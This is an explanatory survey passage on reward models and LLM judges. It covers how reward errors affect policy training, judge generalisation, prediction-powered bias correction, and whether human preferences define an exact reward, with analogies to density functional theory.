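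### When reward errors help

A wrong score can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The starting policy produces the best response 5 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 50 per cent and each bad one 15 per cent, so the average reward is 0. By the formula above, the number for the best response grows at a rate of 0.05 and the number for the mediocre one at 0.4. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response, and the best one becomes rarer. Once the average reward is close to 0.8, the best response has only a small advantage and almost never occurs, so progress nearly stops.

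Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, which makes the average score −0.9. The best response's number grows at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre response's number falls, and the policy moves straight to the best response. Shang and her co-authors prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

Other errors make little difference. A response that scores below the policy's average usually loses probability, so the size of the error in its score hardly matters. An error on a response the policy almost never gives also has little effect for a while. This does not contradict Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed rewards, which requires extreme scores, because Shang's rewards lie between −1 and 1. The harmful errors are high scores for bad responses. Even a moderately high score can do damage by keeping the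 policy near a bad response it already gives often.

In one practical case of partial credit, the team trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, each worth half a point. An instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions taught the model both in about half the runs, but in the rest it learned neither.

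Shang and colleagues then asked whether accuracy predicts which reward model trains a policy best. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again measuring success by ArmoRM's scores. The table shows four of the reward models. Gains are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Gain, Llama 3B | Gain, Llama 1B | Gain, OLMo 1B | Gain, Qwen 1.7B |
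|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 2.21 |
| InternLM2 1.8B reward | 39.0 | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

Of the 13 reward models, the InternLM2 model was the best for training OLMo, but it made the smaller Llama model much worse, so no single score for a reward model could have predicted both results.

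In the main comparison, the team measured accuracy on prompts used in training, with ArmoRM's preferences as the labels, so the same standard defined both accuracy and success. A modified accuracy, which does not count a ranking error if the wrongly preferred response scores below the policy's average, usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. In a further comparison, accuracy on RewardBench 2, relabelled in the same way, was a worse predictor, and the team reports that it correlated negatively with the gain. Rank correlations calculated from their published figures are about −0.2 and −0.4 for the two Llama models and −0.9 for OLMo, but +0.2 for Qwen.

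These negative correlations do not mean that developers should look for inaccurate reward models. Training was brief, with two passes through about 10,000 prompts, so the results mostly show which reward models bring quick gains. They also depend on how ArmoRM scores responses. In the Tulu experiments, which used tests that mostly have right answers, the weakest reward models produced weaker policies. However, Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the trained policies. The GPT model chose the larger Llama model's responses from after training over those from before it 77 per cent of the time when the reward model was RM-Gemma-2B, and 68 per cent of the time when it was the top Skywork model.

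### Functionals defined by where the search ends

If a wrong reward can train a policy faster than the right one, one might judge a reward only by the policy it produces. *Surrogate Functionals for Machine-Learned Orbital-Free Density Functional Theory* (Remme and Hamprecht, 2026) similarly judges a functional by the electron density it produces. Orbital-free DFT searches directly for the density of lowest energy, without solving the one-electron equations of Kohn and Sham. This could make large molecules much faster to calculate, but it requires approximating the kinetic energy as well. Earlier machine-learned functionals were trained to match the true energy for as many densities as possible. A surrogate functional only has to make a particular search, from a particular kind of starting guess, end at the true ground-state density. Its energies may be wrong along the way, and even at the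 end.

Its training therefore needs only correct ground-state densities. Let p be the list of numbers that describes the current density and p* the list for the true one. The network incurs a penalty whenever a step of the search fails to satisfy

distance from p* after the step ≤ 0.9 × distance from p* before it.

If every step satisfies this, the error falls to a tenth of its initial size within 22 steps. A factor below 0.9 would require faster progress, possibly faster than the true energy functional could provide, though a surrogate might still achieve it. The wrong objective could then guide the search better than the right one, as in Shang's example.

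The network also satisfied the training objective in ways that didn't solve the problem. When Remme and Hamprecht trained it on densities scattered at random around the true one, it could learn the dense cores of the atoms, which are the easy part, and miss the bonds. They call these failures loopholes. To fix them, they ran the search during training and applied the penalty to the densities it visited, much as Skala's designers trained on self-consistent densities.

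On small molecules, the surrogate's density error was 1.2 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 1.4 for the best earlier functional of this kind, and the search took about half as long. On larger molecules, which tested extrapolation, the surrogate's error was 8.2, compared with 6.8. Its error rose to 12.0 without a preparatory step that becomes slow for large systems, though omitting that step made no difference for small molecules. Compared with functionals trained to imitate the true energy, the surrogate was more accurate on familiar molecules but less accurate on unfamiliar ones. This is what one would expect if imitating the physics helps outside the training data, but two data sets are too few to establish a rule, and the functionals also differ in other ways.

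Remme and Hamprecht want to keep some of the physics. The simplest surrogate is a bowl with its lowest point at the right density, but to build one for a new molecule, the network would already need that density. They suspect that a landscape shaped partly by real energies is easier to learn. They also propose a stronger version that would give the correct energy at the end of the search, which chemists need to calculate the energy of a reaction.

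### Fidelity or outcome

The right standard for a reward model depends on what happens to it after the policy is trained. Someone who trains one policy with a fixed procedure and then discards the reward model needs only a good policy, so the reward model should be judged by the policy it produces. A benchmark can do little more than rule out the weakest candidates. The sensible test is to train the policy briefly with each remaining candidate, then run longer training with the winner. The longer run is needed because the reward model that improves the policy fastest may also be the first to mislead it.

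Fidelity matters when the score itself is used, as in best-of-N sampling, comparing language models, or calculating a reaction energy. It also matters when the procedure may change, because a good outcome is evidence about one combination of objective, starting point and search. The InternLM2 reward model shows that such an outcome can be weak evidence about another combination. A reward model that ranks responses correctly for the right reasons is more likely to remain useful with a new policy, although the policy may still learn slowly from it.

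Judging a method by its outcome also requires a way to tell whether the outcome is good. Remme and Hamprecht could compare their densities with reference densities calculated in advance. For mathematics and code, developers can check answers or run programs. For open-ended chat, Razin and Shang and their colleagues relied mainly on ArmoRM, the reward model that led RewardBench in 2024 but got nearly a quarter of the benchmark's harder chat pairs wrong. Judging chat by outcome still depends on the fidelity of the model or person scoring the result.

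## Fine-tuned judges, and judges corrected with human labels

Developers evaluating a chatbot usually have trusted human labels for only a small share of its answers. They can fine-tune a judge on those labels and hope it grades other answers as the labellers would. Or they can leave the judge unchanged, use the labels to estimate how far its average score is from the human average, and correct for the difference. The fine-tuned judge is supported only by its test results. The corrected average also has a proof behind it, but the proof covers much less than a developer might want.

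### The first fine-tuned judges

Around 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open language models to grade answers as well as GPT-4 did. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four of these judges, which had 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two responses, Prometheus to grade one response at a time, and Auto-J to do both.

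On its own test set, each judge was comparable with GPT-4. JudgeLM gave the right verdict 82 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for GPT-4. Prometheus's grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, against 0.74 for GPT-4. The judges did much worse on each other's tests. JudgeLM's correlation on Prometheus's test was 0.40. Prometheus judged 25 per cent of JudgeLM's pairs correctly when it had to name the better response, and 54 per cent when it graded the two responses separately. On most sets of pairs in which the wrong response was longer or more fluent, all four judges did worse than guessing, choosing the correct response in 17 to 47 per cent of pairs, while GPT-4 did so in 64 to 77 per cent.

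Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each model into a classifier for one task. Auto-J and Prometheus scored about the same whether or not the instructions told them to look for a particular quality, such as factual accuracy. The team also trained DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text but cannot generate it, on JudgeLM's data. DeBERTa scored 81 per cent on JudgeLM's test, almost as high as JudgeLM, so a judge evidently did not need to follow instructions to do well on that test.

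However, GPT-4 was much stronger than the models these judges were fine-tuned from, so some of the judges' weaknesses may have existed already. Comparing a judge with the same model before fine-tuning is more informative. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that judges images. They trained it on yes-or-no questions about single images, then asked it to choose between two images by the same criteria. The table gives its safety scores, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

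| Version of the judge | One image, as in training | Two images, a new format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the labels, gave the best score on the training format but made the judge far worse than the untrained model on the new one. The reinforcement-learning version, which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and was rewarded when the verdict was right, improved on both formats. Someone choosing a judge by its score on the training format would therefore have wrongly picked the fine-tuned one.

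### Judges trained on older models' responses

A judge also has to grade new material whenever developers release better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges handle this change in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They took questions with known answers from DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Nine language models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, the models fell into two groups. The older, weaker ones were right in 17 to 26 per cent of attempts, and the newer or larger ones in 42 to 50 per cent. Singh and colleagues then paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model, so that a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

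They fine-tuned three language models as judges, training them to imitate correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o, to favour correct verdicts over incorrect ones using DPO, or to do both. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives the combined method's percentage accuracy on mathematics questions that were not in the training data.

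| Judge | Responses to grade | Untrained | Trained on older responses | Trained on newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older | 30.8 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer | 27.8 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | Older | 33.8 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| Ministral 8B | Newer | 29.1 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Older | 40.8 | 71.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Newer | 38.0 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

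With every model and method, judges trained on older responses were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the drop is partly because better models' mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining better measures how outdated a judge has become. Retraining on newer responses raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics and by 1.3 to 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro. It did little harm on older responses, where the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on the mathematics questions than judges trained on those responses.

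An outdated judge can still be much better than an untrained one. Training the Mistral judge on newer responses improved it by 33 points on those responses, and training it on older responses improved it by 27 points on the same newer ones. Continuing to train an old judge on newer responses helped less than retraining from the original model. With DPO, the version of continued training that Singh and colleagues highlight gained between 0 and 3.3 points on the newer responses, while retraining gained between 4.3 and 7.0.

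New questions could reduce a judge's accuracy more than new models could. The Mistral judge trained on newer responses scored 81.3 per cent on fresh responses to questions from its training data, but 71.1 per cent on unseen questions. The untrained Mistral model scored about 38 per cent on both sets, so the unseen questions were not harder. The judge had probably learned the answers to some of its training questions, which would help it assess new responses to those questions but not to others. Testing it with fresh responses to old questions would therefore overstate its accuracy on new ones, much as testing a functional on the energies used to fit it overstates the functional's accuracy.

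A program can check the answers to all of these questions, so developers hardly need a judge for them. The same training might work better or worse on open-ended chat, where nobody can build such clean pairs.

### Results from 2026

Newer judges still give uneven results. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, tested several on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, which has 620 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Three large specialised judges, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, scored about 90.5 per cent on RewardBench but only 63 to 66 per cent on JudgeBench. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, scored 89.9 per cent on RewardBench and 67.1 per cent on JudgeBench. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also finds most specialised judges, including a later version of Prometheus,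 too limited for general use.

Qian and colleagues' judge is also fine-tuned, yet it reached 74.5 per cent on JudgeBench with only 14 billion parameters. They trained it on transcripts in which several models discuss a pair before deciding, and then used reinforcement learning. Their main comparison leaves out the Qwen model they started from, so it does not show how much the training contributed. Training on a few hundred more labelled examples from data related to JudgeBench raised the judge's score to 77.9 per cent. This suggests that a judge can be prepared for a new subject with few labelled examples, but the added examples also bring the training data closer to the benchmark.

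A fine-tuned judge seems to generalise better to new cases the more closely they resemble its training data. *DRAFT* (2026) reports on judges that decide whether an AI agent has acted safely. After ordinary fine-tuning on one data set, a judge gave nearly the same verdict for every case in a very different one. When trained on another set, the judge did well on a benchmark with similar agents and risks. The paper's alternative training method worked better on the dissimilar data.

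*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can find where a customer-service agent broke company rules. A small Qwen model (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned on 1,400 airline examples, beat the leading general models and also worked well in healthcare and insurance. Even GPT-5 got every turn right in only 47 per cent of airline conversations and about 30 per cent of those in the other two industries. However, the same program had generated all the conversations, and it kept only the rule violations that a language-model judge had missed. This selection may have put the general models at a disadvantage, and the fine-tuned judge may have learned what the program's violations look like.

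*RoboJudge* (2026) is less open to this objection because its tests came from other groups. Fine-tuning raised a video judge's correlation with human ratings of physical plausibility from 0.18 to 0.35 and improved the judge on a second outside benchmark. So fine-tuning does not always narrow a judge, but 0.35 is still too low to rely on its individual ratings. In each of these cases, developers had to collect labels for the new material to find out how well the judge had generalised.

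### Estimating a judge's bias

If developers need labels for the new material anyway, they can use them to correct the result directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe how in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a judge has scored N answers that nobody has labelled, as well as n answers that people have labelled. The corrected average is

average judge score on the N answers − average of (judge score − human score) on the n answers.

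For example, suppose a judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 400 answers, the judge passes 79 per cent and humans pass 71 per cent. The judge therefore overestimates the pass rate by an estimated 8 points, and the corrected rate is 80 − 8 = 72 per cent.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many random samples. The average over the N answers estimates the judge's pass rate for the whole population of answers, and the average difference in the labelled sample estimates the judge's pass rate minus the human one. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the human pass rate. This holds even if the judge is bad. A judge that passed every answer would have a pass rate of 100 per cent on both sets and an estimated bias of 29 points, so the corrected rate would be 71 per cent, the same as the human pass rate in the labelled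 sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of labels.

The quality of the judge affects the precision instead. The variance of the corrected average is

variance of (judge score − human score) / n + variance of judge score / N.

In the example, suppose the judge and the humans disagree on 56 of the 400 labelled answers (14 per cent), with the judge wrongly passing 44 and wrongly failing 12. The difference between the two scores on each answer is then 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.134. Dividing this by 400, adding 0.16/10,000 for the judge's scores and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The 400 labels alone would give 71 per cent with a standard error of 2.3 points. Using the judge therefore reduces the standard error about as much as nearly 200 extra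 labels would. Having it score a million more answers would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 labels.

A bad enough judge makes the corrected estimate less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If the judge tossed a coin for each answer, the corrected average would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 3.4 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1, which the program estimates from the data. A useless judge gets a weight near 0. For the judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives a pass rate of 71.7 per cent and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

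The formula is much older than language models. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator and use it to combine a small survey with cheaper information about the whole population. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to measure how many of the top results in a ranked list are relevant. The correction, like a calculated Hubbard U, comes from measuring the error it is meant to remove. For this correction, the proof is exact as long as its conditions hold.

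With very few labels, the method can do worse than using the labels alone, because there is too little data to estimate the uncertainty or the best weight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore sets a minimum of 15 labels in its software. In 3.7 million simulated tests with judges of varying bias and noise, the software kept false alarms at the intended rate.

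### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can achieve with pass-or-fail scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Using the judge is then worth at most multiplying the number of labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

and no other unbiased method can do better if it samples answers at random and treats the judge as a black box. In the example ρ² is 0.42, so the judge could make 400 labels worth at most about 680, however many answers it scored.

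The limit is tighter when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90 per cent accurate. Out of 100 answers, 10 are wrong and the judge makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so a failed answer is as likely to be right as wrong. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half in all such cases, provided the judge is right at least half the time, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

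This theorem does not cover the earlier example, because there the judge's verdicts are 86 per cent accurate while only about 72 per cent of the model's answers are good. The more general limit still keeps the saving below half. Dorner and colleagues also found savings below half in most of their experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, it stayed below 2 for all the models. Letting the judge report its confidence instead of a plain pass or fail improved the results somewhat, but the factor stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded models of about its own strength or better.

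The limit is looser when an answer is easier to check than to produce. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 4. A leading model grading a weaker one may therefore save many labels. The saving is smallest for a new model that is better than every available judge, and developers also know least about such a model.

A judge that often agrees with humans still needs correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85 per cent of the time can have a bias of up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, it could put two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by almost 30 points. In another of their examples, which uses yes-or-no questions, the judge reverses the whole ranking. Every model correctly answers the questions the judge gets right, so the models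 differ only on the questions it gets wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### What the proof requires

The labelled answers must be a random sample. If the developers in the example asked people to check only answers that the judge had passed, those people would reject 44 of every 316, or 14 per cent, and the corrected pass rate would be 66 per cent instead of 72. The rate would be too low because the sample contains none of the good answers that the judge wrongly failed. Labelling only the answers that users complain about would distort the result in a similar way.

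The labelled answers must also come from the same population as the rest. A bias measured for one model may be wrong for another, even if the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rates for both. In the example, the judge passes 96 per cent of good answers and 38 per cent of bad ones. For a model whose answers are good half the time, it would report a pass rate of 67 per cent, which is 17 points too high. For a model whose answers are good 90 per cent of the time, it would report 90 per cent, with almost no bias. Subtracting 8 points would be wrong in both cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's two pass rates into its estimate. These rates may stay steadier than the overall bias as models improve, but this is not guaranteed, because a better model's bad answers may be more convincing.

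Populations also change over time. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with humans as users, company rules or cases change. One remedy is to keep labelling, as in the system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), where people rate a sample every week and the developers retune the judge if it has drifted too far. Replacing the judge also requires a new estimate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), scores shifted when a different judge graded the same answers, and stronger judges still favoured longer responses and responses in certain positions.

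The judge must not have learned from the labels used to measure its bias. A judge that had memorised all 400 labels would match the humans perfectly on those answers, so its estimated bias would be zero and the correction would leave its pass rate unchanged, however wrong it was. Choosing the judge's instructions by how well they reproduce the 400 labels has the same effect to a lesser degree. A developer who wants to both fine-tune and correct a judge could use half the labels for each. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, make fuller use of the labels by training several versions of the judge, each without a different part of the labels, and measuring each version's errors on the part it has not seen. They found this consistently more precise than setting part of the labels aside for training.

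Finally, the method treats the human labels as the truth. The 72 per cent in the example estimates the share of answers these labellers would pass if they checked them all. If confident writing impresses them too much, the corrected rate includes that error. The rate also depends on who did the labelling if the labellers disagree.

### Averages, single answers and training

Correcting the average does not make any single verdict more reliable. In the example, about 14 per cent of the answers the judge passes are bad, and the correction does not identify them. Subtracting 8 points from every answer's score would give the right average but leave the answers in the same order, so best-of-N sampling would still choose the same response.

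The correction does not improve the judge as a source of rewards either, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the trained policy unchanged. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately from its usefulness in training, including how often it gives the same score to different responses to a prompt, which the correction cannot change.

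Training also changes the population of answers. Suppose a policy learns to give only the kinds of answers that the judge already passes, in the same proportions as before. The judge's pass rate rises to 100 per cent, and subtracting the old bias of 8 points gives an estimated true rate of 92 per cent. But humans would pass only 272 of every 316 such answers, or 86 per cent. If training also increased the share of bad answers that the judge passes, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the human one would grow, as the gap between proxy and gold rewards did in Gao's experiments.

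Developers can still use the method to monitor training if they label a new random sample of the policy's answers at each stage. They could then tell from the corrected average whether quality had begun to fall while the judge's scores kept rising. With 400 labels per stage and a judge as good as the one in the example, the difference between two stages has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a fall of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance.

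## Whether there is an exact reward to approximate

When developers say that a reward model or judge is wrong, they imply that some score would be right. Chemists can call a density functional wrong because Hohenberg and Kohn proved that an exact one exists. The nearest result for rewards holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which case those choices determine the reward of each response up to a constant for each prompt. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question that can't be settled by proof.

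### When choices determine a reward

Suppose we know exactly how often people prefer each response to a prompt over every other response. An exact reward would be a set of scores from which the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces all these percentages. Under the formula, the difference between two responses' scores is the log odds, the natural logarithm of one response's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The differences from response a to b, b to c and c back to a cancel, so an exact reward exists only if the log odds add up to zero around every such loop.

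*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that this condition is also sufficient. If it holds and the comparisons link all the responses, a reward exists and is unique up to an additive constant. To construct it, one gives some response a score of zero and scores each other response by adding up the log odds along any chain of comparisons leading to it. The loop condition ensures that every chain gives the same score.

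This resembles the first theorem of DFT, by which a ground-state density fixes the potential up to a constant. The condition that choices come from a reward also has a counterpart in DFT, where the density must be the ground-state density of some potential. Some mathematically acceptable densities fail this condition, but it holds wherever chemists need it because a molecule's density always comes from the pull of its nuclei. No law of nature similarly makes people's choices come from a reward.

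Uniqueness is also weaker in practice. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that each item in preference data is typically a unique prompt and response, so few comparisons share a response. The reward model can link comparisons only through features their responses share. Even if an exact reward exists, the data may provide little information about its value for unfamiliar responses.

### A check with three percentages

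Suppose people prefer a to b 70 per cent of the time, and b to c 70 per cent of the time. If the difference in reward equals the log odds of being preferred, each of these leads is about 0.85. Then a leads c by about 1.69, so people should prefer a to c 84.5 per cent of the time. If they prefer it only 60 per cent of the time, no reward fits all three results exactly. The same is true for any other formula in which the chance of being preferred rises with the difference in reward, because a would lead c by at least as much as it leads b, and people would therefore prefer a to c at least 70 per cent of the time.

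Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to these data. With equal numbers of comparisons, it predicts about 60, 60 and 70 per cent instead of 70, 70 and 60, but it does put the three responses in the order that the majorities favour. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without ties, scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities do not form a cycle. If a beat c only 40 per cent of the time, the majorities would form a cycle, and no ranking could agree with all three.

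Real percentages never satisfy the loop condition exactly, because they come from limited samples. Xing tested whether the deviations were larger than chance would produce, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Deviations around loops made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from sampling alone. Chance would produce a share this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

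The violation is real but small. Allowing for sampling noise, Xing estimates that giving each model a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, out of at most one bit per vote. But each score rated a whole model, and pooling votes over many people and prompts can itself create loops. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether one person's choices among responses to one prompt would fit a reward.

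### What the fit finds instead

When no exact reward exists, the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the developers collected. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent. A beats both rivals, but a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons ranks B first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if every response can have its own score, the fit ranks responses by their average chance of winning, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. B's average is 64 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for A.

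If we add a paraphrase of B that people like exactly as much as B, B's average falls to 59 per cent because it wins only half its comparisons with the paraphrase. A's average stays at 60, so A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. This could easily happen, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

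Xing attributes such percentages to people noticing some differences more easily than others. A might be much better than C in a way that takes effort to see, such as avoiding a subtle error, while B's advantage over C is obvious. However many labels developers collect, they cannot tell from the choices alone whether a difference in quality is small, or large but overlooked.

Pukdee and colleagues show that developers can guarantee an exact reward by controlling how they make the data. If they draw every preferred response from one source and, independently, every rejected response from another, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. The reward of a response is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A response that is three times as likely under the first source as under the second has a reward of about 1.1.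 This reward describes how the two sources differ, which may not reflect what anyone prefers.

### How stable people's choices are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. This rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

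This inconsistency does not rule out an exact reward, because the Bradley–Terry formula already treats choices as partly random. If a person picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, two separate choices will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. Under the formula, a reward difference of about 1.4 produces that 80 per cent rate. An exact reward is harder to define when choices depend on something other than the responses.

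Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators' answers often don't reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form preferences on the spot, so the wording of a question or the order of the options can change the answer. Annotators may also understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could have a consistent reward, but they would be scoring different things.

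When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, so the supposed target depended heavily on whose answers they kept. They still think annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they accept that even a weak preference can be useful for training.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. The result is hard to interpret because the page did not show the other response for comparison, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Participants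 may also have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they chose, which does not mean they had no reason for choosing it.

The problem remains when language models replace people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found, in every combination of model and data set it tested, more intransitivity than random noise could explain. In a test of moral dilemmas, one model made choices that no single ranking can produce: it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

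### Conflicting preferences and personal rewards

Combining people's preferences can create cycles even if each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses, from best to worst, as abc, bca and cab. Two prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators often disagree about matters such as length, format, personal taste and when to refuse a request, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to match.

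Even without a cycle, people's combined choices may not reveal which response they value more on average. Suppose a third of users prefer response a by 6 points, the rest prefer response b by 1.5, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. On average, a is worth 1 point more, but it wins only 45 per cent of comparisons, so a fitted reward model will score b higher. Halpern and colleagues point out that different populations can produce identical percentages, so more labels of the same kind cannot solve this. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help, under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

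One response is to give each user a separate reward. Since no single user labels enough data to train a whole reward model, developers usually combine a few shared components with different weights for each user. This removes the conflict between users, but not any inconsistency in one user's preferences.

Current reward models are not good at picking the response that meets a particular user's criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write pairs of responses, one that met a user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5. The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right response at most 75.9 per cent of the time. Five models trained for personalisation scored between 49 and 68 per cent.

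These figures don't show that personal rewards are impossible to learn. The general models were not given the user's profile, so they could succeed only where personal criteria overlapped with general quality. The rejected responses were also of slightly lower general quality, rated 4.3 to 4.7 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, while the chosen ones were rated 4.9 to 5.0. The personalised models were at a different disadvantage, because the data had only one question per user and some of their methods need several.

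### Proved properties and chosen requirements

An exact constraint in DFT follows from the definition of the exact functional. To prove a similar constraint on a reward, we must first choose what the reward should measure. Suppose it is the average of everyone's personal rewards. Then if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response must have the higher reward. Adding near-copies of other responses also cannot change a response's reward.

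Majority consistency requires the reward to agree with every majority whenever the majorities form a ranking. The average reward violates this in the example above, where most users prefer b but a has the higher average. We therefore have to choose between the average reward and majority consistency, and neither choice is a mathematical mistake.

Insensitivity to paraphrase is mostly a requirement that developers impose, since people do care about wording. A reward model that scores two responses separately is automatically insensitive to their order, but order may still influence the people or judges who supply its labels.

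Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both unanimity and majority consistency when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A small example based on their construction has four responses with two features each. Seventy per cent of people score a response as its first feature plus three times its second, and the other 30 per cent score it as minus its first feature. Everyone compares every pair and always picks the response they score higher.

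| Response | Features | Score for the 70 per cent | Score for the 30 per cent | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.07 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.65 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everybody prefers d to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher. The fit has only two weights, about 0.42 and 0.23, and comparisons between responses that lie far apart mainly determine them. Those comparisons lead to a large weight on the first feature, which is slightly lower for d than for c. The unanimous comparison has little influence because c and d are so similar. If each response could have its own score, the fit would rank d above c, since d would have a higher average chance of winning.

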